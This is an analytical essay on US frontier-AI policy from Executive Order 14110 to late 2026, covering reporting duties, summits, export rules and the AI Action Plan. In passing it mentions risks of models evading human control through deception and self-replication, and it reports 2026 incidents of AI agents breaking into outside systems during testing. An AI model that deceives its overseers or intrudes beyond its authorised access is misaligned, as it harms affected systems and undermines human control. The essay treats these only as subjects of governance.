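Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied this duty to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such a risk were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Seven months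 later, the ministers in Seoul named two of the same dangers.

A developer had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the order set thresholds in computing power:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
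| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster at the threshold would take about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, presumably because a much smaller model can be dangerous if it specialises in DNA.

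Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report test results but not to run tests, although the Mercatus Center describes it as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". Until the government issued testing guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication. The section did not allow the government to stop a release, however alarming the results were.

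### A Cold War law for a new purpose

Those limits reflected the law Biden used. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. To study whether industry can do so, the government may demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

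The Commerce Department then had to explain how AI safety tests related to the supply of military goods. In its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were adopting AI, so the government had to know which models were reliable and secure. Its final argument, and the one most relevant to catastrophic risk, was that industry must prepare for adversaries or terrorists who use the models to develop weapons.

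Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, told Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, that the Defense Production Act was meant for wartime procurement. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the reporting duty, complains in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that Raimondo answered with other examples of the act's use, such as semiconductors, instead of defending this one. Alan Estevez, one of her under secretaries, gave a better answer in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce agency responsible, when he pointed to the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". That is a reasonable defence of a survey, though it would have been a poor one for a licensing system, which the order did not attempt.

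### One survey and an unfinished rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department issued a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Raimondo discussed the plan at a Stanford University event. No model then on the market was known to have passed 10^26 operations, so the survey mostly concerned models that companies had yet to build.

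In autumn 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that developers of the most powerful systems had reported their safety test results, training plans and large computing clusters. The law keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were. Wang and colleagues found only two companies sharing private information with the government, but they searched public documents, which may understate what officials knew because of this confidentiality.

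In September 2024 the department proposed making the survey permanent. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned to do in the next six months. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. That day Trump rescinded the whole order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. This ended the duty to report less than 15 months after Biden signed the order.

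### Two late measures

Biden added two more measures in his last three months. The first, National Security Memorandum 25 of 24 October 2024, made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary safety tests. It directed the institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that behave maliciously on their own.

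The memorandum's instruction is very close to what a good international commitment would have looked like, with a named actor, a number, a deadline and a clear subject. But Biden gave it to American officials and did not promise it to any other country, and it depended on companies' cooperation. The memorandum also had commercial aims. Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure cites it as a source of the policy of promoting a competitive AI industry (Federal Register, 2025).

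The second measure was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, again using a threshold of 10^26 operations. Eighteen allies had easy access to chips, most other countries faced limits, and China remained largely cut off.

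The rule could have reduced catastrophic risk by making dangerous models harder to steal or copy, though it was also plainly meant to preserve America's lead. Other governments had not agreed to it, and some disliked it. Singapore, which had helped lead the first joint test by the network of AI safety institutes two months earlier, was not among the 18. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

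| | Names catastrophic dangers | Legally binding | Promised to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | Yes, loosely |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty | No | Only on states that ratify, once in force | Only if ratified |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | Yes | Yes, on companies | No |
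| National Security Memorandum 25 | Yes | Only on federal agencies | No |
| Chip export rule | Indirectly | Yes, on exporters | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in all three columns. The reporting duty and the export rule have both ended, but the United States had not promised either one to other governments.

### Why officials preferred voluntary terms

The administration did not promise more mainly because it lacked the legal power to do so. Hoxtell's interviews suggest that American negotiators wanted a meaningful treaty but did not want to get ahead of domestic policymaking. Congress was still debating what to do about AI, and the president could use only the powers that existing law gave him. If the negotiators had accepted binding duties for companies, they would in effect have promised that Congress would pass a law.

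Officials also worried about stifling innovation. In her London speech in November 2023, Vice President Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and asked for legislation that would make AI safer without stifling innovation. Hoxtell found that governments negotiating the treaty had the same worry, which helped keep detailed rules on research out of the text. When Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the October 2024 memorandum, he stressed that AI was developing quickly and unpredictably, though he was explaining why the technology was difficult to govern rather than defending voluntary measures.

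The lack of a statute is a good reason not to promise what companies would do, but a much weaker reason not to promise what the government itself would do. Biden could order an American institute to try to test two models within 180 days, so he could also have told Britain or the other Seoul signatories that the institute would try this and share what it could of the results.

### Was soft law the right first step?

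The treaty's slow progress is the best argument for starting with soft law. The Council of Europe began work on a legal framework for AI in 2019 and serious negotiations in the spring of 2023, but the text still had no legal effect in late 2026. The Bletchley governments agreed on their declaration within a few months, and China signed it. Governments that write binding rules early may also choose the wrong ones. Hoxtell describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to control before regulators understand its effects and much harder to control afterward. The dilemma is a reason to keep rules flexible, but also a reason not to wait too long.

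Voluntary measures can end after an election, as critics point out, but so can binding ones. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's binding executive order, while the companies' voluntary pledges survived and the government institute went on testing models by agreement. It is therefore more useful to ask whose consent a new government needs to undo a measure than whether the measure binds companies. Trump needed nobody's consent to revoke the order, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. The Council of Europe's AI convention, if ratified, would have been only slightly safer than the order, because Article 35 lets any party leave on little more than three months' notice, and American presidents have withdrawn from other treaties without asking the Senate.

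The Trump administration was free to choose weaker terms, and its June 2026 order left early access to frontier models voluntary. Defense One (2026) reports that the order asks for 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and bars agencies from requiring licenses for AI products.

A statute would have given the reporting duty the best chance of surviving, but only Congress could pass one, and the administration was right not to wait for it. But the administration's reasons for choosing voluntary terms do not explain why those terms were so vague. A promise with no legal force can still include a number and a date, as Biden's instructions to American officials did. At Seoul, the United States could have told its partners that it would keep requiring reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and would consult them before stopping. No court could have enforced this, but Trump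 would have broken a promise to other governments when he revoked the order without consulting anyone.

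## Whether 2025 was a sharp reversal

On the day he took office, President Trump ended the requirement that frontier developers report to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and many observers concluded that American policy had reversed. According to TechSpot, Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround from what we saw with the Biden administration". National Public Radio titled its report *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025).

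That August, Jakub Kraus, a writer on AI policy, made the fullest version of the claim in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Kraus argues that democratic governments had stopped warning about AI's risks and started promoting its benefits in one international forum after another, mainly because of the Trump administration's influence.

McBride was judging a speech, while Kraus was judging a change of mood across many governments. Both could be right even if the United States had not withdrawn any of its promises on catastrophic risk. Whether it had withdrawn any depends on what American officials said, refused and cancelled.

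### Fifteen minutes in Paris

Vance's main points on 11 February 2025 were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias", and that it should create jobs for American workers (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or only the company. That check is reasonable, since a start-up can't afford as many lawyers as Google, but who benefits from the rules doesn't determine whether the risks are real.

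Near the end of his speech, Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He had already promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse quite well but leaves out loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

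Most of Vance's complaints about safety were about speech. He objected to European rules on "so-called misinformation" and to AI image generators that had shown George Washington as black. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, accused one non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Vance did not mention biological weapons or model testing, and he did not cancel any programme.

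Vice President Harris had put disinformation and biased facial recognition under the heading of AI safety, along with engineered pandemics. This made it easier for a politician who objected to work on the first two to reject "safety" as a whole, including work on pandemics that he might have supported under another name.

### The statement that Washington would not sign

The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). This refusal is probably the most cited evidence of a reversal, so the statement's contents matter.

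The six numbered paragraphs of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) do not contain the words "catastrophic", "severe", "frontier" or "misuse", but they contain "trustworthy" three times. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI. The signatories used the word "risks" once, when they promised to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". So the only risk they named was disinformation, a near-term harm that Vance considered a pretext for censorship.

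The practical measures were about subjects other than catastrophic risk. Nine countries had launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the scientific panel and global dialogue planned in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the Biden administration had supported. Because the panel could examine catastrophic risks, this commitment was the most relevant part of what the United States declined to endorse, apart from a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

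The signatories also show how little the statement required of governments. They include the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po, alongside China and India.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence of a retreat on catastrophic risk. A government that cared only about catastrophic risk could also have rejected the statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague. Britain complained that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Scholars quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States, which the British government denied.

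The Americans had different objections. CSIS reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. They also worried that a foundation launched at the summit would channel money to French-speaking countries, according to TechSpot. None of these objections is about weapons or loss of control, but they do show a new hostility to multilateral texts. After Vance's speech, it is hard to imagine him signing a stronger statement on frontier risks either, though nobody offered him one.

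The two governments also declined two companion statements, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. One dealt with AI's effects on workers, and the other called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in warfare. The second is closer to catastrophic risk, but the contrast with Biden is modest because the ten measures in his administration's declaration on military AI included no restrictions on such systems.

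### A G7 statement without the word "safety"

Four months later, the G7 leaders met in Alberta, Canada, and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus points out that the statement does not contain the word "safety". The leaders' main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. In an annex, they set out plans to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

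This was a large change for the G7, which had warned in October 2023 about models making copies of themselves. It was especially large for the United States, which had supplied much of the G7's earlier language on risk. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, said the G7 code of conduct was "built heavily upon" the companies' commitments to the White House.

Still, the leaders withdrew nothing in Alberta. The code of conduct remained in place, and companies kept reporting how they followed it. Kraus also shows that before ChatGPT the G7 had been mostly enthusiastic about AI, with milder warnings about bias, privacy and misuse. Over that longer period, the alarm of 2023 was the exception, and in 2025 the leaders returned to something like their earlier tone, though with fewer cautions.

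Some of Kraus's other evidence is about near-term harms. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed a pledge against deceptive AI content in elections. It expired at the end of the year, and the 2025 conference produced no replacement. When Britain's institute dropped "Safety" from its name, it said it would no longer focus on bias. Kraus reasonably counts these as retreats from AI safety in the broad sense that Harris used. But an institute that stops studying bias to spend more time on weapons has not retreated from work on catastrophic risk, and may be doing more of it.

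NATO is a better example for Kraus's case. In its 2025 plan for adopting new technology faster, the alliance accepted that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part of innovation". A faulty AI system can do much more damage in an army than in an office.

### What the Action Plan kept

The most important American document of 2025 on this question is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July (reproduced in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan opens with a promise to remove "red tape" and praises Trump for rescinding Biden's executive order, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks.

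America's AI Action Plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers. It also recommends that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to run the tests and keep them up to date.

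The plan went further on biology. A person who designs a dangerous pathogen on a computer still has to obtain its genetic material, and many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers. Under the plan, any institution that receives federal research money would have to use suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence ordered. The plan calls for the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This requirement is stricter than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations, and it can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model helped with the design.

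America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpreting what happens inside models, controlling AI systems and making them harder to trick. This research is relevant to loss of control, but the plan justifies it by the needs of defence and does not list loss of control among the national-security risks.

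The White House's summary web page, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists 30 sections of the plan. Two are mainly about mass-casualty dangers and cyberattacks, and a third covers research on interpretability and control. These are a small part of a plan mostly about building and selling AI, but catastrophic risk was also a small part of Biden's diplomacy. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on evaluating frontier models first among those the Institute for Law & AI was "particularly excited about". The institute is a think tank that studies the legal side of AI risk, so its approval is some evidence against a sharp reversal.

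Of the five questions, the plan gets a clear "yes" on the one about its subject, and it assigns work to named agencies. However, its actions are recommendations, those on testing and biosecurity have no dates, and the White House did not promise any of them to another country. The plan lists frontier model testing under international diplomacy and security, but the recommendations there mention American agencies, developers and researchers and no foreign institute. The biosecurity section does mention allies, and the White House hoped to secure international adoption of the screening rules once the tools had matured.

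The plan was hostile to most existing international work on AI. It listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among bodies that had proposed AI frameworks, and said that "too many" of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Kraus notes that the G7 code touches on the topics the White House wanted to delete. If the plan was referring to that code, it was dismissing a largely American text. The plan still called for American diplomats to stay in these bodies and argue for approaches that promoted innovation and countered authoritarian influence.

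### France turned first

Some of the changes in 2025 began earlier, so the Trump administration cannot have caused all of them. Kraus considers France the clearest case. The French government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued that companies should regulate themselves. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

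France was also planning its summit well before the American election of November 2024. The British had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while the French, according to CSIS, invited more than 1,000 and announced over €109 billion of investment in AI. President Emmanuel Macron described a European model of AI that protected intellectual property, creativity and children, but he did not mention safety or fundamental rights. The organisers had nearly finished the closing statement before Vance arrived. The Council of the European Union circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) for adoption on 7 February, with only "a minor update in the title".

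If Harris had won the election, the Paris summit would still have been mostly about investment, the signatories of the Seoul statement would still have arrived without proposals for severe-risk thresholds, and the closing statement would have been much the same. Harris's government would probably have signed it, but that would have done nothing about pathogens or runaway models. It is harder to say whether the G7 statement would have been different. Canada was the host and all seven governments agreed to the text, but the others were also trying to avoid a quarrel with Trump, who was imposing tariffs on several of them.

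Other changes depended on who was president. Harris would surely have kept Biden's executive order and its reporting duty, and the United States would probably have remained chair of the international network of AI safety institutes. These changes matter more for catastrophic risk than anything in the Paris statement, but they received much less attention than Vance's speech.

### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

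Over the following year, American officials repeated their objection to international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, raised it at the UN Security Council in September 2025. The United States also boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, but because of an unrelated dispute with South Africa, so the boycott is poor evidence about US policy on AI.

In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to the next AI summit, in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled with approval that Vance had tried to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He added that the administration had said so many times, and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised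 control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this position as the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty", which in practice meant that other countries should buy American AI systems and run them under their own laws.

The next day, the United States signed the summit's declaration. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that Britain, the other government that had refused to sign in Paris, did too. China, Russia and Iran also signed, according to MeriTalk. The declaration has seven "pillars", including economic growth, science and access to AI resources. The pillar closest to catastrophic risk is "secure and trusted AI". According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration made no concrete commitments and only highlighted voluntary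 initiatives. Fortune (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

Brookings called the American signature in Delhi noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. It shows that the administration would sign a multilateral text on AI if it found the wording harmless. Hardly anyone would read that signature as a return to safety, and the Paris refusal should not be read as an abandonment of it either, because governments can sign or refuse such documents for reasons that have little to do with the risks of AI.

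Kratsios had also been open to domestic rules, though he objected to foreign and international control. Brookings reports that he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework.

### A hoax, then a task force

Trump's words and actions in the autumn of 2026 are hard to reconcile. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later, he signed the safety accord with six AI companies.

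On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that has since set deadlines for those companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Another intelligence official already controls the classified test of models' hacking abilities. Intelligence agencies know more about attackers than the Commerce Department, which led the testing under Biden, but they are much less likely to tell the public what they find.

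In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

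The president had therefore moved some way from "hoax" in two months, but he had not accepted that governments should make binding rules. Neither his words nor Harris's speech is a good guide to what their administrations did. The agencies' actions and the texts that officials signed are more reliable.

### The American position in three autumns

| Mechanism | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
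| Naming the danger | Weapons and loss of control, in the Bletchley and Seoul texts | Weapons and cyberattacks, in the Action Plan | Biological and chemical threats, hacking, and models that enter systems in unintended ways, in the company accord |
| Severe-risk thresholds | Proposals planned with other governments, none made | None | A classified American threshold for hacking ability |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, with two developers; two sets of results published jointly with Britain | Voluntary, under a renamed institute | Voluntary, with five developers; the institute has stopped publishing its research |
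| Reports from developers | Compulsory above 10^26 operations | Not required | Not required |
| Company pledges | White House commitments and Seoul pledge | Both still in place | A further accord, with dates for hiring auditors and setting up safety teams |
| Network of government institutes | Chair | Member, with Britain taking over as coordinator | No longer in charge, but still an influence on methods |
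| AI talks with China | One round held; human control over nuclear launches affirmed | Not resumed | A standing dialogue and an agreed channel for incidents |
| Council of Europe treaty | Signed, not ratified | No change | No change |
| Global governance | Support for UN texts without legal force | Rejected; Paris statement refused | Rejected; Delhi declaration signed |

Between late 2024 and late 2025, the clearest losses were in the rows on developers' reports, the Network and global governance. Testing, the company pledges and the treaty hardly changed in form. In 2026 the United States did more in several areas than it had at the end of Biden's term, though mostly by itself, with its own companies or with China. Only the reporting duty has disappeared without a replacement, because early access to models remains voluntary and so doesn't replace it.

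The table doesn't show how much work was being done. "Voluntary testing" describes both a small institute that was just getting started in 2024 and a much busier one in 2026.

### Reversal, continuity or a change of direction?

The best evidence that the United States reversed the substance of its policy is that it ended the reporting duty and the export controls on model weights. It also stopped backing the International AI Safety Report. All three were real losses, but the first two were domestic measures. Most people who call 2025 a reversal rely instead on Vance's speech and the US refusal to sign the Paris summit statement, which changed far less.

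The opposite reading is that policy continued and only the rhetoric changed. Its supporters can point to the testing of models for weapons and hacking, which continued under the new president despite his administration's hostile rhetoric and the renaming of the institute that does it. The continuity also goes back further than they usually claim. Biden's negotiators had fought to keep binding rules for private companies out of the Council of Europe treaty, and Harris had said that regulation must not stifle innovation, a milder version of one of Vance's four points. Neither administration wanted an international body to regulate American developers.

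This reading wrongly treats international cooperation as merely symbolic. The Biden administration used the G7, the UN and the Network to spread American ideas about risk, while the Trump administration used some of the same forums to resist regulation and sell American technology. It told its testing centre to guard against foreign rules, and Vance told the Paris audience that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter regulation of its technology companies abroad. Kraus adds that a presidential order of February 2025 threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes. An ally that proposed an international limit on frontier models in 2025 would have expected the United States to oppose it, whereas a year earlier it might have expected the United States to be sympathetic and agree to a working group.

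The best reading is that the United States reversed its aims, its choice of forums and the direction of its diplomacy, but it had few international obligations on catastrophic risk to reverse. On this view, McBride was right about the speech, and Kraus was right about the mood and that Trump was a major cause of it, though France shows that he was not the only cause. Neither showed, or really claimed, that the United States had broken a promise.

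The events of 2026 also suggest that the Trump administration had not abandoned the subject for good. It set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability and agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, which it would be unlikely to do if it did not believe in catastrophic risk. It seems to believe in some of these risks, treat them as national security matters, and want to involve as few other governments as possible.

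### Losing progress without breaking a promise

The Biden administration had promised other countries very little on catastrophic risk, so Trump had little to withdraw. That alone does not show that little harm was done.

The ozone treaties show that a government's loss of interest can matter even when it has committed to little. If a major government had lost interest in 1986, between the loose Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, it would have broken almost no obligation, but the world might not have got the protocol. The protocol's value didn't depend on how little governments had already signed.

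Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in late 2024 the governments behind the Seoul statement had a 20% chance of agreeing on a working severe-risk threshold by 2028, and that the American change of direction cut this to 5%. The United States would have broken no legal obligation, but the chance of getting a threshold would have fallen by three-quarters. That would be a heavy loss if a threshold would have prevented a serious attack.

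Nobody can know the actual probabilities, but the chance of progress under Biden's approach was probably low to begin with, given how little the Seoul signatories had done about thresholds before the Paris summit. The lower that chance was, the less progress Trump can have lost by dropping the approach. On the other hand, the institutes had just learned to test the same model in two countries, and a rule to make developers' reporting permanent was in draft. Work at that stage takes little effort to continue but is slow to restart once the staff have left.

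Kraus makes the strongest argument that the delay matters. International policy takes years to negotiate, AI has no body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and there is still no reliable way to verify that a country is keeping an agreement about its models. Governments that wait for a crisis will have to negotiate agreements, set up an agency and develop verification methods in a hurry.

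Kraus also gives the case for waiting, which is that early rules can fit the technology badly. For example, a requirement to test each model once before release assumes a clear line between training a model and using it. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into outside systems while developers were still testing the agents, which partly supports this argument. A Seoul-style agreement on pre-release tests might have done nothing to prevent those intrusions, though governments already comparing test results might have heard about them sooner.

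The dialogue with China has since restored some of what was lost in 2025, but America's allies have gained less. Under the Seoul statement, 27 other signatories would have had a say in setting the threshold for danger, but the United States set its 2026 threshold alone.
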